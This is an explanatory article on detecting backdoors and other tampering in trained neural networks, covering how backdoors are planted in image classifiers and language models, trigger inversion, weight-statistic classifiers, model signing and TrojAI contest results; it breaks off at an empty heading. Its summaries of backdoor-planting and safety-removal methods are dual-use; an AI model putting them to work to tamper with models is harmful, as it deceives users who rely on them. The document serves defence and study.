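# Detecting attacks on trained neural networks beyond backdoors, and testing whether trojan detectors generalise

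## Attacks on trained networks and what a trojan detector inspects

A trojan detector takes a trained neural network and returns a score for how likely the network is to contain a backdoor. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone planted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Backdoors are a practical concern because most organisations download a network or pay someone else to train it, and the file they receive contains millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them.

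Backdoors are one form of tampering, which means any unauthorised change to a network's weights or architecture. An attacker can also flip bits in the memory that holds the network, hide a file in its weights, overwrite a fact it has learned, or retrain a chatbot until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Most of these attacks need no trigger. Researchers designed trojan detectors for attacks that use triggers, so the detectors may not catch the others. Whether they do depends on what the attack changes and what the detector measures.

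### How a network works and how a backdoor gets in

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a grid of numbers called a weight matrix, adds another list of numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, writes this as a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where w_i is the weight matrix of layer i, b_i is its list of biases and φ is the non-linear function. The entries of a_i are the activations, one for each neuron in the layer. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training unless someone alters them.

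Training searches for weights that bring a network's outputs on labelled examples as close as possible to the labels. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and continues the search on new examples, usually far fewer of them. It may adjust every layer or only the last few. Fine-tuning takes little compute, which is why so many people adapt existing models this way, and an attacker needs no more compute than they do.

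Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector using a collection of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They copied some of the images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and changed the label on the altered stop signs to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard detection network on the original and altered images together. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

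Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only about 2.5 percentage points on images with the trigger.

### Three meanings of network structure

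"Structure" can mean a network's layout (the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the function each layer applies), the values of its weights, or the pattern of neurons that are active together. An examiner can see that pattern only by running inputs through the network and recording the activations.

The stop-sign attack shows why it matters whether a detector inspects a network's layout, weights or activity. The attacked network had the layout the user had asked for, so checking the layout would have found nothing. Its weights differed from those of an honestly trained network, but honest training runs from different random starting points also produce different weights. The clearest sign was in the activity. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that were active only when the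 trigger was in the image. However, they knew the trigger and could show it to the network, which an examiner normally can't do.

### Which attacks change what

The table sorts attacks into families, meaning groups that change a network by the same means.

| Attack family | When the attacker acts | What changes in the network | Trigger needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Before or during training or fine-tuning | Weight values, often in many layers | Yes |
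| Altered layout | When someone defines the network, or before passing it on | Layers or the functions they apply | Usually |
| Bit flips | Mostly after training, while the weights sit in memory | A small number of stored weight values | Optional |
| Hidden files | Usually after training, before distribution | The least significant digits of many weights | Usually not |
| Fact edits | After training | One or a few weight matrices, often along a single direction | No, though the same method can plant a backdoor |
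| Triggerless data poisoning | Before or during training or fine-tuning | Weight values, often in many layers | No |
| Removal of safety training | After training, by fine-tuning or direct editing | Weight values, or an added adapter (a small set of extra weights) | No |

The last column has few clear-cut answers because the same method, such as flipping bits in memory, can serve different purposes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that make models slow or costly to run, covers both tampering that affects every input and tampering that affects only inputs with a trigger. One bit-flip attack in the survey disables the signal that ends a language model's answer, so the model keeps generating text until an outside limit stops it. The attacker needs access to the machine or to another program running on it. One way to flip bits is Rowhammer, which disturbs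 memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes its use during fine-tuning to plant a backdoor.

Editing facts in a trained language model can also implant an ordinary backdoor, though this is an unusual way to do it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme called TrojAI, describes an attack named BadEdit. It uses a method for rewriting single facts to tie a rare word to an output of the attacker's choice. The attack needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate was often near 100%.

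Extracting a file hidden in a network's weights usually doesn't depend on the network's behaviour, since a separate program can read the file directly from the weights. But *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which a sequence of trigger inputs makes the network itself output the attack code.

Changes to a network's architecture are probably the easiest attacks to catch. TrojAI left them out of its tests because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask about any difference.

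### Attacks that leave the network unchanged

The table omits some of the best-known attacks on machine learning. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among the most widely studied classes, and of these only poisoning has to change the network.

Evasion attacks use adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with a small, calculated alteration that makes the network misclassify them. Gu and colleagues call these bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker works out the alteration after training and does not modify the network. Theft by querying also leaves the network unchanged. The thief sends it a large number of inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs.

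Inspecting the network therefore cannot show that either attack happened. A detector computes a score D(Θ), where Θ is everything in the network's file, both layout and weights. If an attack leaves Θ unchanged, the score is unchanged too, whatever function D is. An examiner who suspects theft has to look at the query logs.

Inspection can show that a network would be easy to fool, but this can lead to false alarms. A clean network may have a weak spot where one small patch causes it to misclassify many images, which looks very much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say these false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, even though the test team trained its models to resist adversarial inputs as far as was reasonable.

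### Weight analysis

The first main kind of detector examines a network's weights without running the network. The examiner computes summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and trains a simple classifier on them using networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

Singular values give the strength of each independent direction in which a weight matrix acts. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples its first input and leaves its second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Adding 2 to the bottom-right entry is a rank-one edit, a change along a single direction, and it makes the singular values 3 and 3. Swapping the two rows of the original matrix leaves them at 3 and 1. This is useful because swapping rows only renumbers the neurons, which an attacker could do freely to confuse a detector that compared weights position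 by position.

Weight analysis is fast and does not require a trigger to exist. But it must be trained on example networks, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked less well as networks grew. They attribute this to large networks having room to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. They caution that size itself may not be the whole cause, because larger networks also yield more summary numbers, and a classifier then needs more examples to avoid fitting noise.

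### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the network's behaviour to the trigger. The best-known version is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which deals with image classifiers. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the steps. The examiner picks a label, such as "speed limit", and searches for the smallest alteration that makes the network give that label to images of every other class, then repeats the search for each of the other labels. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut, so the label the attacker chose should need a much smaller alteration than the rest.

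The examiner decides whether an alteration is "much smaller" than the others by comparing its distance from the median size with the typical distance. Suppose a network has seven labels and the search returns alterations of size 20, 70, 85, 95, 100, 110 and 120, where size is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The median is 95. The distances from it are 75, 25, 10, 0, 5, 15 and 25, and their median is 15. Multiplying 15 by the constant 1.4826 converts it to the scale of a standard deviation, giving about 22.2. Each distance is then divided by 22.2. The label with size 20 scores 75 / 22.2 ≈ 3.4, while the next smallest, at 70, scores only 1.1. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, a score above 2 would occur about one time in twenty, so the examiner has good reason to suspect the first label.

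These searches are slow. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average to check one object-detection network in a round with a 10-minute limit. A detector called ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by searching fewer pairs of classes and image regions.

The method also assumes that the trigger is one fairly small pattern that works on many different inputs. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier versions miss triggers such as a change of image style, which alters every pixel.

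The search has no trigger to find in two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker removes a chatbot's safety training, and the chatbot then gives harmful answers to plain requests, with no added pattern needed. In the second, an attacker rewrites one fact, or poisons the training data so that one photograph gets the wrong label, and the attack creates no pattern that carries the bad behaviour over to other inputs. The search still returns a best candidate for every label, because a large enough alteration can push almost any image into almost any class, but if none stands out, the network passes as clean. Zhu, Ning and colleagues, who studied the single-photograph case, also concluded that existing detection schemes fail there because they depend on reconstructing the trigger or on its strong features.

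### How to read a detector's score

The AUC is the probability that a random tampered network scores above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives two tampered networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network at 0.9 scores above all three clean ones and the network at 0.4 scores above two, so the tampered network scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.0.

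Acting on the scores requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags one of the three clean networks, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces that rate to zero, but at both thresholds the detector misses the tampered network that scored 0.4. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but little help in deciding whether to trust an alarm.

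The attack success rate measures how often the attack works, not how well a detector performs. If an attacker shows a network 200 stop signs with yellow squares and the network classifies 180 of them as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%.

### What TrojAI found

Most of the large-scale evidence on trojan detectors comes from TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the work to more types of model and to removing backdoors. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the aim was to detect trojans in a completed AI system before deployment. The examiner was assumed to have the finished network, as a buyer would, but little or no information about how it was made.

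The programme ran as a series of contests. Research teams received a set of networks to practise on and submitted their detectors as software, which NIST then ran on networks it had kept back. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes this arrangement. By the end, the test team had built 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. The networks ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (weights and biases).

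Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the programme, especially as models grew. The scores broadly support this, but inversion detectors varied widely in quality. In the image round of February 2021, one team's inversion detector reached an AUC of 0.93 and another's reached 0.61. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams scored 1.00, but the test set had only 12 models.

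The methods that did so well on language models also differed from the original idea. BAIT, which won that round, searches for the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as an opening and checks whether the model continues along one fixed sequence with suspiciously high probability. This avoids having to search an enormous number of possible triggers, but it relies on the attacker having planted a fixed sentence.

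The perfect scores also did not hold up when the backdoors were less reliable. The test team ran the four best detectors from the same round, all with an AUC of 1.00, on 12 further models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. Reese and colleagues describe detecting trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem and list models above about seven billion parameters among the areas that still need work.

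*CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a later version of inversion for language models, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests it on backdoors in four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The method recovered the one-word trigger "seriously" in every run. For the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously", it succeeded in 24 to 30 runs out of 30, depending on the model and the data, while a rival method succeeded in 7 to 19. Longer triggers are harder to recover because there are many more possibilities. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and fragments allows 100,000 triggers of length one and 10^15 of length three, far too many to try one by one.

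## Checking the file, the layout and the available reference model

Before running any statistical detector, an examiner can check that the file is the one the publisher released and that its layout matches the published design. These checks take little effort, rarely raise false alarms and rule out many kinds of tampering. The kinds of tampering that remain possible depend mostly on whether the examiner has a reference model, which is a trusted network to compare with the suspect one.

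### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. If a downloaded model has the same digest as the publisher's release, the examiner can treat the two files as identical.

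This makes a hash far more sensitive than any detector that measures weights or behaviour. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002% of them (roughly 5,600) in 332 seconds. On eight harmless test prompts, the altered model's top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original's at every position checked. A hash comparison would expose this change, as it would an edited fact, a hidden file or a retrained chatbot, provided the attacker acted after the publisher computed the hash.

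Checking a digest may not reveal that a model has been replaced, because an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can usually also replace the expected digest printed next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a digest, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

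A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for the whole set. The publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. The check succeeds only if every file matches.

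A successful check shows only that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher will unknowingly sign a backdoored model and every later check will pass. An insider could also alter the model between the end of training and its publication, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points. Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign malicious files. Some systems reduce this risk by using certificates that expire soon after they are issued.

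CoSAI advises recipients to verify a model after downloading it and again immediately before loading it. A signature on the stored file no longer protects the weights once they are in memory, so catching bit flips there requires separate checks while the model runs.

### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

Tools for signing models became widely available in 2025. In April, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a free signing program that supports models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). In June, it published the signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. The signature sits in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

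NVIDIA was the first large distributor to adopt it, and has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and records the event in a public log. This would help users distinguish Meta's models from those an impostor uploaded under Meta's name.

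*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub ran no automated security scans or integrity checks. Hugging Face, the most popular site for open models, scanned uploads for malware, but such scans can't detect a backdoor in the weights because it contains no malicious code.

Even publishers who sign their models often sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. The signature often doesn't cover templates and configuration files because people treat them as code they can edit freely. Signing the entire bundle and verifying the signature when the model runs would block the attack, but this is rare on open model sites.

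Hashing time is one obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte, hashing time on ordinary processors grows in proportion to size, and every modification requires a new hash and signature. It proposes a Merkle tree, built by hashing the model in pieces and then hashing the digests together in stages. After a change, only the digests of the affected pieces and the digests above them need recomputing.

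Quantised models leave a more serious gap. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on a laptop. Someone other than the original publisher usually does the conversion. It changes nearly every byte of the weights file, so the original signature no longer applies. A signature from the person who converted the model shows who made the new file, but that person could have added a backdoor before signing.

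An examiner can get around this by repeating the conversion from the signed original and comparing digests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether publishers disclose enough for this to work. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, 198 had usable files, and none of those recorded everything needed. The missing information was the build environment, which GGUF has no field for. It includes the compiler and its settings for decimal arithmetic, which can change how numbers round.

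The researchers could often repeat the conversions once they had worked out the missing settings. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Publishers could therefore close much of the gap by recording their conversion settings.

When an exact rebuild fails, the examiner has to judge whether the differences look like harmless rounding, which is a much weaker test. In Liu and Tsai's experiments, rounding differences could conceal random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and more if the examiner had to allow for a wider range of build environments. Even 0.2% is a thousand times the share that Tanveer changed in Phi-2. The comparison is loose, since Tanveer altered a model before quantisation, but it shows how much sensitivity an examiner loses without an exact match.

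### Comparing the layout with the published design

If no authenticated digest exists, the examiner can still check the network definition (the code or configuration that sets out the layout) for an architectural backdoor. In this kind of backdoor, the attacker builds the trigger and its effect into the layout instead of training them into the weights.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor built into the layout of an image classifier. An added connection carries the original image past the trained layers to a point late in the network. Fixed functions along this connection return values near zero for an ordinary image and very large values for an image containing a small black-and-white checkerboard. The large values overwhelm the network's normal calculation and ruin its answer.

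On a standard set of images in ten categories, their network classified 80.2% of clean images correctly but only 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. A backdoor planted by poisoning the training data worked about as well. The researchers then discarded the weights and retrained each network on photographs of twelve celebrities. This removed the poisoned-data backdoor, as expected, but the architectural one survived. In their example, the retrained network labelled every photograph with the checkerboard as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that label in advance, because the design had no way to favour one output over another.

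The features that let the backdoor survive retraining also make it easier to spot. Training could learn to cancel the effect of the extra route if it contained trainable weights, so the attacker needs a route from input to output without any. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network that has such a route. An examiner can also calculate the range of values each component could produce and look for components whose output is always bounded by the same constants. The researchers used an automated search to look for less obvious designs, but almost all the resulting backdoors disappeared within a few rounds of further training, and the exceptions needed pixel values that no real image contains.

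These results support Reese and colleagues' view that architectural backdoors are easier to find than changes to weights. But the TrojAI team did not test this argument, and it holds only if a published design exists and the buyer carefully compares the network with it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that even familiar designs circulate in several versions with small, apparently innocent differences. Networks designed by software are even harder to check, because their layouts are irregular and there is often no familiar design to compare them with. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that automated design tools can hide malicious parts inside complex layouts.

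Reading the code does not replace comparing it with a reference model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, planted a backdoor in models that handle both images and text. At one layer, the altered code replaces the activations h with h + sT(x). T(x) equals 1 if the input x contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal, such as promoting a brand. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model behaves normally. They kept the change small and built it into ordinary model operations to avoid suspicion. They note that earlier studies found architectural backdoors hard to detect even in simpler networks.

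This attack still adds code that the official version lacks, and an automatic line-by-line comparison would show it even if it looked innocent. An examiner could also load the suspect weights into a trusted copy of the official code, which would not contain the added logic. TrojAI's argument therefore holds well for a standard design with authenticated code. But an architectural backdoor may be hard to find in a custom network whose only definition comes from the seller.

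### What the suspect model can be compared with

The best reference is an authenticated copy of the same release. The next best is the base model, the general-purpose model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect one. Without either, the examiner may have only a set of clean models with the same layout and purpose, or no reference. The table shows what the examiner can learn in principle in each case.

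| Available reference | What an examiner can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated copy of the same release | Every attack family, if the attacker changed the stored file after release | Anything already in the release, and later changes to weights in memory |
| Base model | Altered layouts; bit flips and fact edits that stand out from the fine-tuning; signs of backdoors, triggerless poisoning or removed safety training in the difference | Anything already in the base model; hidden files, if fine-tuning changed most weights; tampering that resembles ordinary fine-tuning |
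| Population of clean models | Backdoors, mainly in smaller networks; unusual layouts; bit flips that create extreme values; hidden files that disturb the usual pattern of digits | Fact edits and other changes that fall within the normal variation between models |
| Nothing | Backdoors whose trigger or output the examiner can reconstruct; suspicious parts of the layout; removed safety training, by asking harmful questions | Most fact edits, hidden files and poisoning aimed at a single input |

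An examiner who has an authenticated copy of the model knows that every difference from it is unauthorised. If only the base model is available, most of the differences may come from legitimate fine-tuning, and the examiner has to find the suspicious ones. This is still much easier than examining a network trained from scratch. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning from one known source made detection "significantly easier", because a detector could examine just the change from the source.

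Even honestly trained networks differ in their weights because they start from different random values. Suppose a particular weight is 0.50 in one clean network and −0.30 in another. An examiner can then learn nothing from a value of 0.55 in a suspect network. But if the suspect came from a base model where that weight is 0.50, and honest fine-tuning normally moves it by less than 0.01, the same value is a change of 0.05 and deserves attention. Subtracting the base model's weights removes the variation from the random start and leaves a much smaller set of changes to explain.

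TrojAI trained its networks from scratch where it could, partly to make the test harder. It could not afford to do this for large language models, so every language-model round used fine-tuned models. Those results therefore do not show how detectors would perform on a language model that an untrusted supplier trained from scratch.

The same cost makes it hard to assemble a population of clean models. In some later TrojAI rounds, teams received only one clean and one backdoored model to practise on. However, one likely attack leaves a base model available. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name.

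The examiner still has to confirm that the claimed base model is the right one. CoSAI proposes linking signatures so that a fine-tuned model carries a verifiable record of what it came from. Without such a record, an unexpectedly large difference between the two models could mean tampering or a wrong claim about the model's origin. If the base model already contained a backdoor that fine-tuning did not change, subtracting the base model would remove the evidence.

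A second honest fine-tuning of the same base model can be a closer reference than the base model. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, twice on the same text, changing only the random seed, and measured the difference between the models' next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average was 0.057 between the two fine-tuned models and 0.862 between the base model and a fine-tuned one, about 15 times as much. A buyer who knows the training data and can repeat the fine-tuning could compare the supplied model with their own copy to exclude much of the legitimate change.

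Without a reference model, it is much harder to show that a model is clean than to show that it is backdoored. Tanveer tested a scanner that can work without a reference on five backdoored and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the other 18 models, including all the clean ones, "suspicious". A buyer could not have used these results to decide which models to accept.

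### Checking a model that can only be queried

Sometimes the examiner cannot open the file because the model runs inside a device or behind a web interface. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) studied an early version of this problem in *TamperNN*, where the owner of an image classifier wants to check that nobody has altered it since deployment. Before deploying the network, the owner prepares a secret set of inputs, called markers, and records the network's answers. Later, the owner sends the markers to the deployed network and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference proves that it has changed.

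It is difficult to choose markers that will react to a small change in the weights. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Changing the weights slightly moves these boundaries slightly. An input close to a boundary may then cross it and get a new label, but a typical test image is too far away to be affected.

Le Merrer and Trédan tried three ways of making sensitive markers. One used images of random black and white pixels, because training does little to constrain the network's decision boundaries that far from real images. Another made small random changes to the network's weights and kept the test images whose labels changed. The third used an adversarial attack to move test images just across a boundary.

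The tests used three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 100 markers at a time. The changes to the networks included fine-tuning, quantisation, setting small weights to zero and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern of answers that identifies the owner. Ordinary test images changed label less than 2% of the time, compared with up to 86% for markers near a boundary, though the rate for these markers varied a lot with the network and the type of change. In a separate test on a backdoored network, about 45% of the random-pixel images changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary ones.

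If each marker has probability p of changing label, and the markers react independently, the chance that at least one of s markers reveals the tampering is 1 − (1 − p)^s. For the backdoored network, ten random-pixel images with p = 0.456 give a 99.8% chance of detection, while ten ordinary images with p = 0.052 give about 41%. Reaching 99% takes seven markers when p is 0.5 and 459 when p is 0.01. The independence assumption is probably optimistic, because a change that leaves one marker's label intact is likely to leave the labels of nearby markers intact too. An owner should therefore use more markers than the formula suggests and spread them out.

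The approach also worked on five larger image classifiers, the biggest with about 144 million parameters. Setting small weights to zero changed the labels of markers chosen for their sensitivity up to 15 times as often as those of random test images. Neither kind of marker detected very small changes. In one test on the digit networks, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points and no marker changed label.

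A changed answer shows only that the model has changed. Quantising a model to save memory can set off the same alarm as a backdoor, so the owner needs a record of legitimate updates. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the network giving repeatable answers. Many chatbots generate text partly at random, so an owner would have to switch off the randomness or compare how often each answer appears over many queries.

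The choice of queries is especially important for detecting sparse backdoors. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 ranked the same next word first as the original model at every position checked in eight ordinary prompts, so an owner who compared only those top-ranked words would have noticed nothing. Prompts for which the original model is almost undecided between two next words would be more likely to reveal the change, as they are the closest equivalent to images near a decision boundary.

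## Measuring the weights

An examiner who has the model file but no authenticated copy to compare it with can still analyse the weights, usually by training a classifier on measurements of networks known to be clean or backdoored.

### Turning weights into features

The simplest approach reduces each layer to a few summary numbers, called features. Reese and colleagues describe such a detector by ICSI, one of the TrojAI research teams. Its features include the following, where w₁ to w_N are a layer's weights, m is their mean, s is their standard deviation and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix A.

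| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (1/N) Σ wᵢ | Whether weights lean positive or negative |
| Standard deviation | s = √((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − m)²) | How widely the weights spread |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − m)/s)⁴ | Whether a few weights lie far from the rest |
| Frobenius norm | ‖A‖ = √(Σ wᵢ²) | The overall size of the matrix |
| Stable rank | ‖A‖² / σ₁² | Roughly how many directions the matrix acts in strongly |

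For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, a norm of √10 ≈ 3.2 and a stable rank of 10/9 ≈ 1.1. A rank-one edit that adds 2 to the bottom-right entry raises the norm to √18 ≈ 4.2 and the stable rank to 18/9 = 2. In a real network, a matrix may have thousands of directions, so one edit may barely change either number. But the edit itself, a matrix whose only non-zero entry is 2, has a stable rank of exactly 1, as does any rank-one edit to a matrix of any size. This is another reason to subtract the original weights where possible.

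*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of clean and backdoored image classifiers from one TrojAI round. The average norms overlapped so heavily that a threshold on them separated the two groups no better than chance, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy when given the norm of each block of weights separately. The norms therefore contain some information about backdoors, but the researchers had no good explanation of why.

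### Subtracting a reference and choosing weights

Huster and colleagues then dropped the summary numbers and used the weights themselves as features. Their method works on tensors, which are blocks of weights such as a layer's weight matrix. If all the networks came from one base model, they subtract the base model's tensor T_ref from each network's tensor T, and they divide each tensor by its standard deviation:

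T ← T − T_ref, then T ← T / StdDev(T)

Subtracting the same numbers from every network shifts them all equally, which cannot by itself make the two groups easier to separate with a linear boundary. The subtraction probably helps because the division that follows then puts the changes in the weights, rather than the weights themselves, on a common scale. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the networks started from different random weights.

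A network may have tens of millions of weights, but the examiner has at most a few hundred example networks, so a classifier that used every weight could memorise the examples. Huster and colleagues test each tensor on its own and keep the 25 that best separate clean from backdoored networks in a held-out set. Within those tensors, they calculate an AUC for each weight and keep the 1,000 with the largest |AUC − 0.5|. They take the absolute value because a weight that is consistently lower in backdoored networks is as useful as one that is consistently higher.

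Finally, they fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b))

Here x is the list of 1,000 selected weights. Fitting chooses the coefficients c and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for backdoored networks and close to 0 for clean ones. Geometrically, this means seeking a flat boundary that separates the clean networks from the backdoored ones.

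### The order of the neurons

Comparing weights position by position makes sense only if each position plays the same role in every network, but networks trained from different random starting weights are likely to arrange their neurons differently.

Suppose four neurons feed a single output through the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1). Renumbering the neurons could turn this list into (0.9, 0.1, −0.5, 0.2). The network still calculates the same outputs, as long as the weights leading into the neurons move with them. Yet the two lists differ at every position, by as much as 1.4. Sorting each list from smallest to largest removes the difference, because both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9).

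But sorting also discards the link between each weight and its neuron. If an attacker swaps only the −0.5 and the 0.9 in the original list, the output changes because each of those two neurons now has the other's influence. The sorted list is still (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9), so a detector that uses only sorted weights cannot detect the swap.

Huster and colleagues' results show this trade-off. Among networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for those that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and from 0.44 to 0.90 for those that recognise traffic signs. On TrojAI's round 11 networks, which were fine-tuned from common base models, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for a ResNet and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another design. Fine-tuning probably leaves most neurons in the positions they had in the base model, so sorting discards useful information without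 solving a problem. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official test for the whole round.

Another TrojAI team, SRI, trained detectors built to ignore neuron order. In a round on malware classifiers, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, against 0.67 for one that read only histograms of the weights and singular values. Memory limited this approach to small networks. Reese and colleagues report that analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes on the team's graphics card.

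### How well weight analysis worked in TrojAI

The table gives AUC scores from the TrojAI rounds on which Huster and colleagues tested their unsorted classifier. It includes ICSI's scores where Reese and colleagues report them. Each round used a new set of networks. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, here in simulated environments.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | ICSI's summary statistics | Best competitor of the linear classifier |
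|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These results are strong for such simple methods, especially since Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while competitors generally tailored their detectors to each one. ICSI's detector scored between 0.72 and 0.99 overall, including 0.99 in two rounds on malware classifiers and 0.72 in a third.

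Round 13 is the most informative because its test networks differed from the practice networks in their data and triggers. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, and it gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Its cross-entropy, which penalises such errors, was 1.14, whereas answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.69. The only detector to exceed an AUC of 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. In the other rounds, the practice and test networks were made in much the same way, so a high score shows that the classifier can recognise new networks of a kind it was trained on.

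The number of example networks matters too. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 per network design. Round 9 supplied only about 23 for each combination of design and task, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the researchers added the networks from the published test set, the average AUC was 0.77 and none of the nine classifiers scored below 0.6.

### Why large networks are harder

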